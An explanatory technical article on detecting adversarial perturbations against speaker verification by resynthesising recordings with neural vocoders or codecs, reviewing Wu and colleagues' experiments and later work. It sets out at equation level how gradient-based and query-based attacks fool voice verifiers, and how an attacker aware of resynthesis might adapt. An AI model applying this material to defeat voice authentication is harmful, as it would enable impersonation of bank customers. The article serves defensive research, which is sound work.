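# Neural vocoder resynthesis as a test for adversarial speech samples

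## Speaker verification, adversarial samples and vocoders

A speaker verification system decides from a recording whether the speaker is who they claim to be. It can check the recording for tampering by scoring the original, resynthesising it with a neural vocoder (a network that generates a waveform from a coarse description of the sound), and scoring the copy. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, the system flags the recording.

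*Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (Wu, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) proposed this check to address a weakness in speaker verifiers, which banks and access-control systems use to recognise people by voice. An attacker can reverse a verifier's decision by adding a perturbation to a speech recording, so faint that listeners tend not to hear it. Speech with such a perturbation is called an adversarial sample, and any other speech is a genuine sample, whoever is talking. An impostor who simply speaks into the microphone therefore produces a genuine sample, and rejecting it is part of ordinary speaker verification.

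### From waveform to score

The verifier compares two recordings: the enrolment recording $x_e$, which the system stored when the real user signed up, and the test recording $x_t$, which has just come in. It cuts each waveform into short overlapping frames and measures the energy of every frame in a number of frequency bands. Wu and colleagues used frames of 25 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds, and 64 bands. A neural network turns these features into a series of vectors, one per frame, and a pooling step condenses the series into a single vector for the whole recording, however long it is. This vector is the speaker embedding. Training pushes the embeddings of one person's recordings to point in nearly the same direction, so the cosine of the angle between two embeddings can serve as the verification score:

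$$s = f(x_t, x_e) = \frac{e_t \cdot e_e}{\lVert e_t \rVert \, \lVert e_e \rVert}$$

Here $e_t$ and $e_e$ are the embeddings of the test and enrolment recordings. The score lies between −1 and 1, and the system accepts the claim if the score exceeds a threshold. Newer verifiers keep this outline but change the front end. Some now replace the frequency-band energies with features from large pretrained speech models such as wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, as described in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

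A trial compares a test recording with an enrolment recording. Both recordings come from the same speaker in a target trial and from different speakers in a non-target trial. An attacker can therefore have two aims, which *LMD* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls impersonation and evasion. Impersonation raises the score of a non-target trial so that the system accepts the wrong speaker, while evasion lowers the score of a target trial so that the system rejects the right one.

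Some of the attack and defence experiments concern a related task, speaker identification. The system uses embeddings in the same way, but it picks the speaker out of several enrolled people instead of making a yes-or-no decision.

### How an attacker computes the perturbation

Every step from waveform to score is differentiable, so an attacker with full access to the verifier can compute the gradient of the score $s$. For each of the thousands of amplitude values in the recording, the gradient gives the direction of a small change that would raise $s$. Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of this attack on verifiers in *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples*. They perturbed only the test recording, not the enrolment recordings, as a real attacker would probably have to.

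The attack that Wu and colleagues used is the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced for images. It starts from the original recording, $x^0 = x_t$, and repeats

$$x^{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(x^k + \alpha \cdot (-1)^{I} \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^k} f(x^k, x_e)\right)\right)$$

for $K = \lceil \epsilon/\alpha \rceil$ rounds. The switch $I$ is 0 for a non-target trial, so that the score climbs, and 1 for a target trial, so that it falls. The step size is $\alpha$. The clip function keeps every amplitude value within $\epsilon$ of its value in the original recording, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With a step of 1 and a budget of 5, the attack runs five rounds and in each one moves practically every value up or down by 1.

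Such a small change can have a large effect because every part of it moves the score in the same direction. To a first approximation, the score shifts by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient values. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. If the 80,000 values in five seconds of speech (at 16,000 per second) all mattered about equally, the computed perturbation would move the score nearly 300 times as far as typical noise of equal amplitude. Real gradients are less even, and the score is not linear, but the computed perturbation still has the larger effect. Kurakin and colleagues note that images with random noise fool a classifier far less often than adversarial images do, even when the noise is much stronger.

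Two other attacks recur in the literature. One is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It takes similar steps but can start from a random point inside the budget, and can run again from many such points. It also allows other measures of the perturbation's size. For example, Chen, Wang and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation and project the result back inside that limit after every step.

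The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets no fixed limit on the perturbation's size. It searches for the smallest perturbation that works by minimising that size plus a weighted penalty that applies until the attack succeeds. In the version for verifiers, the penalty reaches zero once the score has crossed the threshold by a chosen margin, so an attacker can get a more decisive score by accepting a louder perturbation.

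All three are white-box attacks in this form, since they need the verifier's gradients. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals, but can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it carries over, or can query the target and estimate the gradient from the scores it returns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, took the second route with an attack named FAKEBOB. They reported a 99% attack success rate on three open-source systems, and 100% on a commercial one after fewer than 2,500 queries on average. Secrecy about the model is thus a weak protection if the system hands out its scores. (Some papers in this field write ASR for attack success rate and others write it for automatic speech recognition, which is worth knowing before opening them.)

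### What a budget of 5 means

Researchers state perturbation budgets on two scales. Digital audio commonly stores each amplitude value as a 16-bit integer from −32,768 to 32,767, but many programs divide these values by 32,768 so that they run from −1 to 1. A budget of 5 on the integer scale is about 0.00015 on the −1 to 1 scale, so a budget of 0.002 on the −1 to 1 scale is about 13 times larger.

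Not every paper states its amplitude scale. Wu and colleagues do not, but their step size of 1 and budgets of 5 to 20 make sense only for 16-bit integers, since a change of 5 would exceed the whole range from −1 to 1. *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), which replaces the vocoder with a neural codec, gives no scale either, but its vocoder baseline results match those of Wu and colleagues to the last digit, so the scale is almost certainly the same. Chen, Wang and colleagues mention that they leave the waveform unnormalised. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, state a range of −1 to 1. The budget of 0.002 comes from *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) and could hardly be on the integer scale,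 where it would be far less than one unit.

| Work | Budgets as printed | Scale | As 16-bit integers | On −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 5 to 20 | integer, inferred | 5 to 20 | 0.00015 to 0.0006 |
| Chen, Du and colleagues | 5 to 15 | integer, inferred | 5 to 15 | 0.00015 to 0.0005 |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues (basic iterative method) | 5 to 200 | integer, from "not normalized" | 5 to 200 | 0.00015 to 0.006 |
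| Joshi and colleagues | 0.0001 to 0.2 | −1 to 1, stated | 3 to 6,554 | 0.0001 to 0.2 |
| *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* | 0.002 | −1 to 1, inferred | 66 | 0.002 |

In *Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition* (2023), a budget of 40, evidently on the integer scale, left a signal-to-noise ratio of around 33 decibels, so the speech had about 2,000 times the power of the perturbation. Cutting the budget to 5 should make the perturbation some 18 decibels quieter, if it shrinks in proportion. Joshi and colleagues describe the stronger attacks, at the upper end of their range, as perceptible, and a detection rate at a budget of 5 does not show how reliably those attacks would be detected.

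### Taking a recording apart and rebuilding it

A vocoder usually works from a mel-spectrogram, which is a coarse description of the audio. To make one, a program cuts the waveform into overlapping frames and applies a Fourier transform to each, which gives every frequency a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where it is in its cycle). The program discards the phase, pools the magnitudes into bands on the mel scale, and takes the logarithm of each result. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, which roughly matches human pitch perception.

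Wu and colleagues used 80 bands and one frame every 12.5 milliseconds, which reduces speech with 16,000 amplitude values per second to 6,400 numbers per second. The mel-spectrogram discards the phase and also the fine detail of the spectrum, because each band records its total energy but not how that energy is spread within it. Many waveforms therefore share one mel-spectrogram, and any method of resynthesis has to produce one of them, or something near one.

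Griffin-Lim, the traditional algorithm, has no model of speech. It starts with a guess at the phase and builds a waveform. It then computes the spectrum of that waveform, keeps the phase, replaces the magnitudes with the known ones, and repeats. Wu and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds. When the input is a mel-spectrogram, the algorithm must first estimate the full spectrum from the band totals. The resulting speech is intelligible but audibly distorted.

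A neural vocoder learns from real recordings which waveforms correspond to which spectrograms. Parallel WaveGAN, the model that Wu and colleagues chose, takes the mel-spectrogram and random noise as long as the waveform, and generates all the amplitude values in parallel. It is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated speech from real speech, with a further loss term that penalises differences between their spectra at several frame lengths. Because the noise is random, two passes over the same recording may not produce exactly the same copy.

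Neural codecs were designed to compress audio for transmission and do not use a mel-spectrogram. Chen, Du and colleagues describe the usual three parts. An encoder network turns the waveform into a series of vectors. A quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and in most current designs further codebooks encode the remaining error. A decoder network turns the chosen entries back into a waveform. One version of the Descript codec uses 12 codebooks to compress audio from 256 to 6 kilobits per second. This design does not inherently discard phase, and the information lost depends on the codec's training and bitrate.

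### Counting errors

A verifier can accept the wrong person or reject the right one, and raising its threshold makes the first error less frequent and the second more frequent. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where both are equally frequent. The verifier of Wu and colleagues had an EER of 2.88% on genuine samples, which rose to 74.04% under attack with a budget of 5. An EER above 50% is worse than chance, and occurs here because the attack succeeds on both kinds of trial, so that impostors tend to score higher than the real speakers.

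The detector, which compares the two scores, makes errors of its own, and a toy example shows how to measure them. Suppose the detection threshold is a score gap of 0.10, five genuine samples have gaps of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.12, and five adversarial samples have gaps of 0.08, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31 and 0.40.

- One genuine sample in five exceeds it, so the false positive rate is 20%.
- Four adversarial samples in five exceed it, so the detection rate is 80%.
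- The detector misses one adversarial sample in five. Both error rates are 20% at this threshold, and that is the detector's EER.

With the threshold at 0.15, the false positive rate drops to zero and the detection rate stays at 80%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial sample has a larger gap than a randomly chosen genuine one. The adversarial sample has the larger gap in 24 of the 25 pairs here and the smaller gap in one (0.08 against 0.12), so the area is 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

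An area under the ROC curve of 0.96 makes the detector sound better than saying it misses one attack in five. The area includes thresholds at which the system would flag too many honest callers for any bank to use it, so the detection rate at a low, fixed false positive rate is more useful to anyone running the system.

### Detection and purification

The same vocoder can also be used for purification, in which the system resynthesises every recording, discards the original and scores only the copy. Purification works only if resynthesis moves the score back across the verifier's threshold, whereas detection only requires the score to change noticeably. Wu and colleagues found a large difference between the two in practice. At a budget of 5, scoring the vocoder's output reduced the verifier's EER from 74.04% to 30.37%, which is still far too high for a bank, but the change in score remained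 a good signal of attack.

Detection has drawbacks that purification avoids. Joshi and colleagues class it as a form of denial of service because a flagged speaker gets no decision, even if that speaker is an honest user flagged by mistake. Bai and colleagues add that the right detection threshold may vary across verifiers and kinds of input, whereas purification has no such threshold to calibrate.

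## Why resynthesis should shift the score of an adversarial sample more

An operator can set the detection threshold using nothing but genuine speech. Write $f(x)$ for the verification score of a test recording $x$, leaving out the enrolment recording because it stays the same, and $R(x)$ for the resynthesised copy. The score gap is

$$d(x) = |f(x) - f(R(x))|$$

The operator measures this gap on a set $G$ of genuine recordings, decides how many false alarms are tolerable, and takes the lowest threshold that keeps the false positive rate at or below that target $p$:

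$$\tau = \min\left\{t : \frac{|\{x \in G : d(x) > t\}|}{|G|} \le p\right\}$$

With 1,000 genuine recordings and a target of 1%, the threshold is the eleventh-largest gap, since ten gaps exceed it. At a target of 0.1%, the threshold would depend on the one or two most extreme recordings, so a strict target needs a large set. Wu and colleagues used a version in which the false positive rate equals the target exactly. The form above comes from *MDD* (2025), which replaces the vocoder with a diffusion model, a network that generates audio by removing noise step by step. Bai and colleagues applied the gap rule to several newer purifiers and also computed their thresholds on clean trials only.

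Neither the formula nor the vocoder's training uses adversarial samples, so the operator doesn't have to guess which attack algorithm will be used. Detectors trained on examples of attacks do depend on that guess, and Chen, Wang and colleagues note that these detectors perform much worse on attacks missing from the training data. But the rule controls only the false positive rate, and only for speech that resembles the set $G$. It doesn't guarantee any detection rate, so a badly chosen $R$ could flag 1% of genuine samples and only 1% of adversarial ones.

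### What the gap consists of

Take a genuine recording $x$ and the adversarial sample $\tilde{x}$ that an attacker makes from it. With the copies, that gives four scores, and three differences between them determine the gap:

- $b = f(x) - f(R(x))$ is the ordinary shift, the amount by which resynthesis changes the score when there is no attack.
- $g = f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$ is the score that the perturbation gains on the original recording.
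- $h = f(R(\tilde{x})) - f(R(x))$ is the part of that gain that survives resynthesis.

Substituting the definitions gives the signed gap of the adversarial sample:

$$f(\tilde{x}) - f(R(\tilde{x})) = \left(f(x) + g\right) - \left(f(R(x)) + h\right) = b + g - h$$

The signed gap of the genuine sample is $b$. This follows from the definitions, so it holds exactly for any verifier and any method of resynthesis. In an evasion attack, $g$ is negative, and $h$ normally is too. The two kinds of sample separate well if $b$ is small, $g$ is large and $h$ is small.

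The threshold $\tau$ is chosen so that $|b|$ is at most $\tau$ for all but the tolerated share of genuine recordings in $G$. If an attacker starts from a recording that meets this bound, the detector catches every attack for which $|g - h|$ exceeds $2\tau$, whatever the sign of $b$. A deployed system can't compute the three terms separately because it never has the clean recording, but a researcher who made the attack can.

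An invented example shows how much depends on $h$. An impostor's clean recording scores 0.10 and its copy 0.08, so $b$ is 0.02. An attack raises the original's score to 0.70, so $g$ is 0.60. The detection threshold is 0.08, and the verifier accepts any score above 0.30.

| Invented case | Score of original | Score of copy | Gap | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | passes |
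| Attack, $h = 0.25$ | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.37 | flags |
| Attack, $h = 0.55$ | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | passes |

In the middle row, the copy still scores 0.33, so purification would let the impostor in, but the detector easily catches the adversarial sample. Wu and colleagues saw the same difference in real data.

Strong attacks are easier to detect than attacks that barely work. Suppose three quarters of any gain survives resynthesis, so the gap is $b + g/4$. The attack that reaches 0.70 leaves a gap of 0.17, and the detector flags it. An attack that stops at 0.32, just over the acceptance threshold, has a gain of 0.22 and a gap of 0.075, and the detector misses it.

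Chen, Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they counted only successful attacks. Successful white-box attacks went far past the acceptance threshold, and detectors caught them easily. Successful attacks that were computed on a substitute model and transferred to the target crossed the threshold only slightly, and the best detector had an EER of around 20% on them.

### The same check for images

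The idea was applied to images before speech. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran a classifier on an image and on a simplified version of it, and flagged the image if the two outputs differed too much. They simplified images by storing each pixel with fewer bits or by smoothing neighbouring pixels together. They set the threshold for flagging using only legitimate images, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 5%. Wu and colleagues do not cite this work, so they may have developed the idea independently.

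According to Xu and colleagues, squeezing must reverse the effect of the perturbation on adversarial images and leave the classifier's predictions on legitimate images mostly unchanged. These requirements mean that $h$ and $b$ must be small.

Their results include a case where both hold and a case where one fails badly. Handwritten digits are almost purely black and white, so rounding every pixel to one bit hardly changes them, and the classifier's accuracy fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%. If an attacker raises a pixel's brightness from 0.1 to 0.4, it still rounds to 0, which removes that part of the perturbation. On the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the same rounding also ruined legitimate images. Keeping false alarms down required a threshold of 1.9997 on a scale that ends at 2, and the detection rate was 1.3%.

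With better combinations of squeezers, the method caught 98% of successful attacks on digits and about 85% on photographs, at false positive rates of 4% to 8%. It caught only 20% to 25% of attacks that did not fool the classifier, as expected if $g$ matters.

Detection is harder for speech than for images. An image classifier outputs probabilities that tend to sit near 0 or 1, so if squeezing undoes a successful attack, the prediction typically flips and the difference approaches its maximum. A verifier's cosine score moves continuously, so an attack can succeed by barely crossing the threshold and leave only a small difference between the scores before and after resynthesis.

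MagNet, which Meng and Chen developed at about the same time as feature squeezing, resembles the vocoder check more closely. Xu and colleagues describe it as using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, in place of their own fixed filters. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that stronger settings of existing attacks got past the combined feature-squeezing detector with little visible distortion.

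### Does a vocoder pull audio back towards real speech?

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the vocoder's training. Real speech occupies a small region (they call it a manifold) of all possible waveforms, and a vocoder trained on recordings of people learns to produce waveforms in that region. A genuine sample is already in that region, so it comes out nearly unchanged. They argue that an adversarial sample lies slightly outside it and that the vocoder pulls the sample back "to some extent" towards the recording it came from.

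The claim about genuine speech is plausible, since the vocoder is trained to reproduce real recordings. The evidence offered for it is the verifier's EER on genuine samples, which rose only from 2.88% to 3.39% after resynthesis. But the EER measures $b$ only indirectly, since it wouldn't change if resynthesis lowered every score by 0.2.

The argument is weaker for adversarial samples. The vocoder works from the mel-spectrogram of the perturbed recording, and its training never pairs a perturbed spectrogram with a clean waveform. A perfect vocoder would return audio with exactly the mel-spectrogram it was given. If the verifier computed its score from that mel-spectrogram, the copy and the original would score the same for every recording, genuine or adversarial. In the notation above, $b$ would be 0, $h$ would equal $g$, and the detector would be useless. The check therefore works only because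 the vocoder's features differ from the verifier's, or because its reconstruction is imperfect.

The features do differ, though not by much. The vocoder's mel bands covered 80 to 7,600 hertz and came from frames of 50 milliseconds, twice as long as the verifier's. Some of a perturbation can disappear in between:

- Anything below 80 or above 7,600 hertz never reaches the vocoder.
- A frame of 50 milliseconds blurs changes that the verifier's shorter frames can register, although overlapping frames restore part of that detail.
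- The verifier ignores phase as well, so losing the phase matters only indirectly. A waveform rebuilt with the wrong phase has somewhat different magnitudes when the verifier cuts it into its own frames.
- Both sets of features are logarithmic, so a faint perturbation can change them a lot in bands where the speech is almost silent. If the vocoder renders those quiet bands inaccurately, part of the attack goes with them.

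Wu and colleagues did not vary these settings one at a time, so their experiment doesn't show which loss matters most. But they also ran Griffin-Lim, which is a useful control because it has no model of speech to pull a sample towards. At a budget of 5, Griffin-Lim starting from a mel-spectrogram lowered the verifier's EER from 74.04% to 26.67%, compared with 30.37% for the vocoder. The two methods stayed within four percentage points of each other at every budget tested. Griffin-Lim starting from the full spectrum, which loses only the phase, lowered the EER less, but still to 39.49%.

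So Griffin-Lim, which predates neural vocoders, removes about as much of the attack as a network trained on thousands of recordings. The paper's conclusion lists "better purification ability for adversarial samples" among the vocoder's key properties, but its EERs do not show that the vocoder purifies better than Griffin-Lim on mel-spectrograms. The vocoder does change genuine speech less. Its EER on that speech was 3.39%, against 3.81% and 3.93% for the two versions of Griffin-Lim, and the measured gaps point the same way. The vocoder's advantage seems to come more from a small $b$ than a small $h$.

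Chen, Wang and colleagues raise another objection to the explanation. They write that the training loss of Parallel WaveGAN has no significant correlation with the score gap, which makes the method hard to interpret. They report no measurement of this, but the loss rewards realistic sound and doesn't include the verification score, so a vocoder that sounds better could have a larger $b$.

Their alternative, LMD, makes the gap part of the training objective. A network learns a mask that deletes as much of the spectrogram as possible, with a penalty whenever the score of a genuine recording shifts by more than 0.05. This acts directly on $b$. The case for a small $h$ still assumes that perturbations spread evenly over the spectrogram, so that deleting most of it deletes most of the attack. LMD also has to be trained against a particular verifier, while a vocoder can be used with any. The vocoder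 remained competitive in their own comparison, so their objection weakens the explanation of why resynthesis works more than it weakens the case for using it.

### The codec explanation

Chen, Du and colleagues give a different reason to expect a small $h$ when a neural codec does the resynthesis. A codec has a limited number of codes, so it must keep the essential content of the audio and drop the rest. They consider an adversarial perturbation inessential because the attacker designed it to be imperceptible.

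The mechanism is easy to state exactly. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, write the usual quantiser as a chain. Each codebook $Q_k$ picks the entry $q_k$ nearest to what the earlier ones left over:

$$q_k = Q_k(r_k), \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k$$

Here $r_1$ is the encoder's output, and the decoder rebuilds the audio from the sum of the chosen entries. If a perturbation is too weak to change which entries are chosen, the codec returns the same audio as it would for the clean recording, and $h$ is zero. A vocoder has no comparable step, since its input varies continuously.

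But each added codebook encodes finer detail that the earlier ones left out, and a small perturbation is more likely to change which entry is chosen at that level. Using fewer codebooks therefore makes $h$ smaller but $b$ larger. Prescott and colleagues saw this trade-off in speech recognition, measured by the share of words the system gets wrong. Against attacks computed without regard to the codec, an intermediate number of codebooks gave the fewest errors. Using very few damaged the speech, and using many let more of the attack through.

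The verification results also show that dropping more detail isn't enough to improve detection. Of the 15 codecs that Chen, Du and colleagues tested, the worst was a version of EnCodec with two codebooks and only 1.5 kilobits per second. At a false positive rate of 1% and a budget of 10, it detected 31.83% of adversarial samples. The Descript codec detected 97.90% at 6 kilobits per second, and a 24-kilobit version, which keeps far more detail, detected 97.23%.

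The argument from imperceptibility also has a gap, because a codec won't necessarily discard a perturbation just because listeners can't hear it. What it discards depends on its training and bitrate, and a good enough codec will preserve plenty that nobody can hear.

### Removing the perturbation or disturbing it

Both explanations assume that resynthesis takes the perturbation out. It may not have to. Let $\delta = \tilde{x} - x$ be the perturbation and $\delta_R = R(\tilde{x}) - R(x)$ the change it causes in the copy. For small changes,

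$$g \approx \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta, \qquad h \approx \nabla f(R(x)) \cdot \delta_R$$

The attacker chose $\delta$ to line up with the gradient at $x$. The surviving gain $h$ shrinks if resynthesis removes the perturbation, making $\delta_R$ small. It also shrinks if $\delta_R$ is as large as $\delta$ but no longer lines up with the gradient at the copy.

A control that Prescott and colleagues ran on the Whisper speech recogniser shows how much depends on this alignment. An attack limited to 0.001 on the −1 to 1 scale raised the word error rate from 5.25% to 38.46%, while random noise within the same limit gave a rate of 5.21%. Wu and colleagues report a similar result for the detector. With the false positive rate set to 1%, it flagged 0.97% of recordings with added Gaussian noise, though they do not say how loud the noise was. Random noise barely raises the score, so resynthesis has almost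 no increase to remove.

*Scalable Ensemble-Based Detection Method Against Adversarial Attacks for Speaker Verification* (Wu, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) kept the gap rule and tested many transformations as $R$, one of which added Gaussian noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels. Adding noise leaves the whole perturbation in place, and $\delta_R$ equals $\delta$ if both recordings receive the same noise. Yet at a false positive rate of 1%, this transformation detected 97.16% of adversarial samples, almost as many as the 97.51% detected with Parallel WaveGAN.

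Two speech enhancers, which learn to turn noisy speech into clean speech, reached only 44.84% and 34.90%. They should have been among the best methods if success depended on pulling audio towards clean, real speech. Plain quantisation, with no learned codebook, reached 12.92% at one setting and 67.40% at another, so quantising is not sufficient either. Wu, Kuo and colleagues still attribute the vocoders' success to the vocoders' model of genuine speech, but the result for added noise is hard to reconcile with that being the main cause. The results better fit a simpler explanation, that computed perturbations are fragile and many transformations disrupt them. A good $R$ is then one that disrupts them while barely changing the score of genuine speech.

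This explanation suggests that resynthesis offers less protection against an attacker who knows about it. If resynthesis pulled every input back to real speech, that knowledge would help little. But if it only spoils the perturbation's alignment with the gradient, the attacker can try to compute a perturbation that also aligns with the gradient at the resynthesised copy. Prescott and colleagues found a sign of this in speech recognition, where the advantage of an intermediate number of codebooks largely disappeared once the attack followed gradients through a smoothed version of the quantiser.

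## The first detection experiment, with Parallel WaveGAN

Wu and colleagues tested the check against an attacker who does not know about it. Their paper, posted in 2021 and finalised in 2022, was among the first to look for adversarial speech this way. Researchers still compare newer methods with it. In 2024, for example, Chen, Du and colleagues used its detection rates as the baseline for their codecs.

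### The set-up

The verifier was a variant of the widely used x-vector system. Wu and colleagues trained it on the development sets of VoxCeleb1 and VoxCeleb2, two large collections of celebrity speech. Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman (*VoxCeleb*, 2017) built VoxCeleb1 from YouTube videos, so its recordings are less controlled than studio speech.

The verifier's EER on clean speech was 2.88%, which was typical at the time. *In defence of metric learning for speaker recognition* (Chung, Huh and colleagues, 2020) tested similar networks on the same test set with many training objectives, and most of the EERs fell between 2.2% and 3.1%.

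The experiment used the 37,720 trials of the VoxCeleb1 test set. According to *Exploring the Encoding Layer and Loss Function in End-to-End Speaker and Language Recognition System* (2018), the set contains 4,715 recordings of 40 speakers, and exactly half of the trials are target trials. Half of the attacks were therefore attempts at evasion and half at impersonation. The trials are far from independent because there are eight for every recording, and 40 speakers is a small sample.

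The attack was the basic iterative method with a step size of 1 and budgets of 5, 10, 15 and 20. It ran only for the minimum number of steps needed to reach the budget, so the results at a budget of 5 come from a very quiet and very short attack. An attacker who kept adjusting the perturbation within the same budget could probably move the score further.

The experiment used a Parallel WaveGAN vocoder trained on the development set of VoxCeleb1 for a million iterations, which took about five days. None of the test recordings were in that set. Yamamoto, Song and Kim (2019) reported in *Parallel WaveGAN* that their model had only 1.44 million parameters and generated speech more than 28 times faster than real time. At that speed, resynthesizing a five-second recording would take under a fifth of a second. The verifier must also score the resynthesized copy, which roughly doubles its work.

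No established baselines existed, so the experiment used three other methods for comparison: Griffin-Lim from the mel-spectrogram, Griffin-Lim from the full spectrum, and a Gaussian filter. The filter smooths a waveform by replacing each amplitude value with a weighted average of its neighbours.

### Resynthesis fails as purification

Wu and colleagues began by scoring only the vocoder's copy, as a purification system would. The verifier's EERs were as follows.

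| Budget | EER on the original | EER on the vocoder's copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean speech) | 2.88% | 3.39% |
| 5 | 74% | 30.37% |
| 10 | 90.57% | 52.20% |
| 15 | 95.65% | 65.75% |

At a budget of 10, a system that relied on the resynthesised copy would do slightly worse than chance. The paper concludes that using vocoders directly as a defence "does not work" for speaker verification, although Joshi and colleagues had reported good results with one for speaker identification.

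An attack can push the EER above 50%. Suppose that after the attack four impostors score 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, while four real speakers score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.55, the verifier accepts three of the four impostors and rejects three of the four real speakers. Both error rates are 75%, and so is the EER. The attack has put most of the scores in the wrong order, and changing the threshold cannot correct the order. Reversing every decision would lower the error rate to 25% on these eight trials, but it would give the wrong decision for most recordings that had not been attacked.

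Resynthesis still moved a great many scores a long way, which is all that detection needs.

### Detection rates

The detector did much better. The table gives its detection rates at two budgets and two false positive rates, along with the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

| Method | Budget 10, 5% false positives | Budget 10, 0.1% | Budget 5, 5% | Budget 5, 0.1% | AUC, budget 10 | AUC, budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
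| Parallel WaveGAN, trained on VoxCeleb1 | 97.30% | 88.60% | 89.33% | 68.58% | 0.991 | 0.965 |
| Parallel WaveGAN, trained on other speech | 94.07% | 78.24% | 81.21% | 53.18% | not reported | not reported |
| Griffin-Lim from mel-spectrogram | 85.37% | 59.66% | 68.07% | 40.98% | 0.954 | 0.875 |
| Griffin-Lim from full spectrum | 84.64% | 44.72% | 71.29% | 34.28% | 0.959 | 0.899 |
| Gaussian filter | 61.56% | not reported | 68.57% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

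A bank that takes 100,000 genuine calls a day would wrongly flag 5,000 of them at a false positive rate of 5%, and 100 at a rate of 0.1%. Few banks would accept 5,000 false alarms a day. Louder attacks were easier to catch. At the 0.1% rate, the detector caught only about two in three adversarial samples with a budget of 5, but nearly nine in ten with a budget of 10 and 96.04% with a budget of 20.

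Wu and colleagues write that the vocoder detected more than 90% of adversarial samples "in most cases". It did so in 11 of the 16 combinations of budget and false positive rate that they tested. Four of the other five had a budget of 5, where the detection rate never reached 90%. The quietest attack was the hardest to detect at every false positive rate, and a listener would also be least likely to notice it.

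The detection rates count every adversarial sample, including those that failed to fool the verifier. At a budget of 5, many must have failed, because an EER of 74% means that the verifier still judged about a quarter of the trials correctly at the EER threshold. Failed attacks tend to change the score less, so the detection rate among successful attacks was probably somewhat higher than 68.58%.

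The authors appear to have set the detection threshold on the genuine versions of the same trials used to test detection. The false positive rate therefore matches its target by construction, but it may not match for new callers. At a rate of 0.1%, only about 38 of the 37,720 genuine trials lie above the threshold. Because the same recordings recur across trials, a few unusual recordings could determine the threshold.

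Wu, Kuo and colleagues partly repeated the experiment, testing Parallel WaveGAN again with a verifier that had the same EER on clean speech. They do not state the budget, but Chen, Du and colleagues give it as 15. The detection rates were 97.51% at a false positive rate of 1% and 94.07% at 0.1%, compared with 97.56% and 93.89% in the original experiment. The two teams shared members and used the same attack, so the agreement is good evidence that the numbers are reproducible but weak evidence that they apply elsewhere.

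Their study also reports how many impersonation attempts got past both the detector and the verifier. The verifier alone accepted about 95% of attempts. With the vocoder check in front of it, 0.89% got through at a false positive rate of 1%, 3.94% at 0.1% and 13.19% at 0.01%. The check therefore stops most of these attacks, but the protection weakens quickly as the operator lowers the false positive rate to avoid rejecting honest users.

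### The baselines

The vocoder beat Griffin-Lim in every setting, and by more as the settings became stricter. At a budget of 20 and a false positive rate of 5%, Griffin-Lim from the mel-spectrogram detected 95.39% of adversarial samples and the vocoder detected 99.76%. That difference might not justify five days of training. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Griffin-Lim detected 72.53% and the vocoder 96.04%, probably because Griffin-Lim shifts the scores of genuine samples more, which raises the detection threshold.

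The areas under the curve obscure much of this difference. At a budget of 10 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, Griffin-Lim from the mel-spectrogram missed 40% of the attacks and the vocoder missed 11%, although their areas were 0.954 and 0.991. The area is also a poor guide for choosing between versions of Griffin-Lim. Starting from the full spectrum instead of the mel-spectrogram gave a slightly larger area at this budget, but a detection rate 15 percentage points lower at the 0.1% false positive rate.

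The Gaussian filter did worst, and its detection rate fell as the attack grew stronger. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected 68.57% of adversarial samples at a budget of 5, 61.56% at 10, 51.29% at 15 and 34.54% at 20. A likely explanation is that smoothing leaves much of the perturbation in place. As the budget grows, the original's score has less and less room to rise, since a cosine cannot exceed 1, while the copy's score keeps rising and the gap between them narrows. Griffin-Lim from the full spectrum had a milder form of this problem. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its detection rate stayed at about 45% for budgets of 10, 15 and 20.

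A louder attack is easier to detect only if resynthesis still removes much of its effect. Parallel WaveGAN did so at every perturbation size Wu and colleagues tested, but the largest was 20, or 0.0006 on the −1 to 1 scale.

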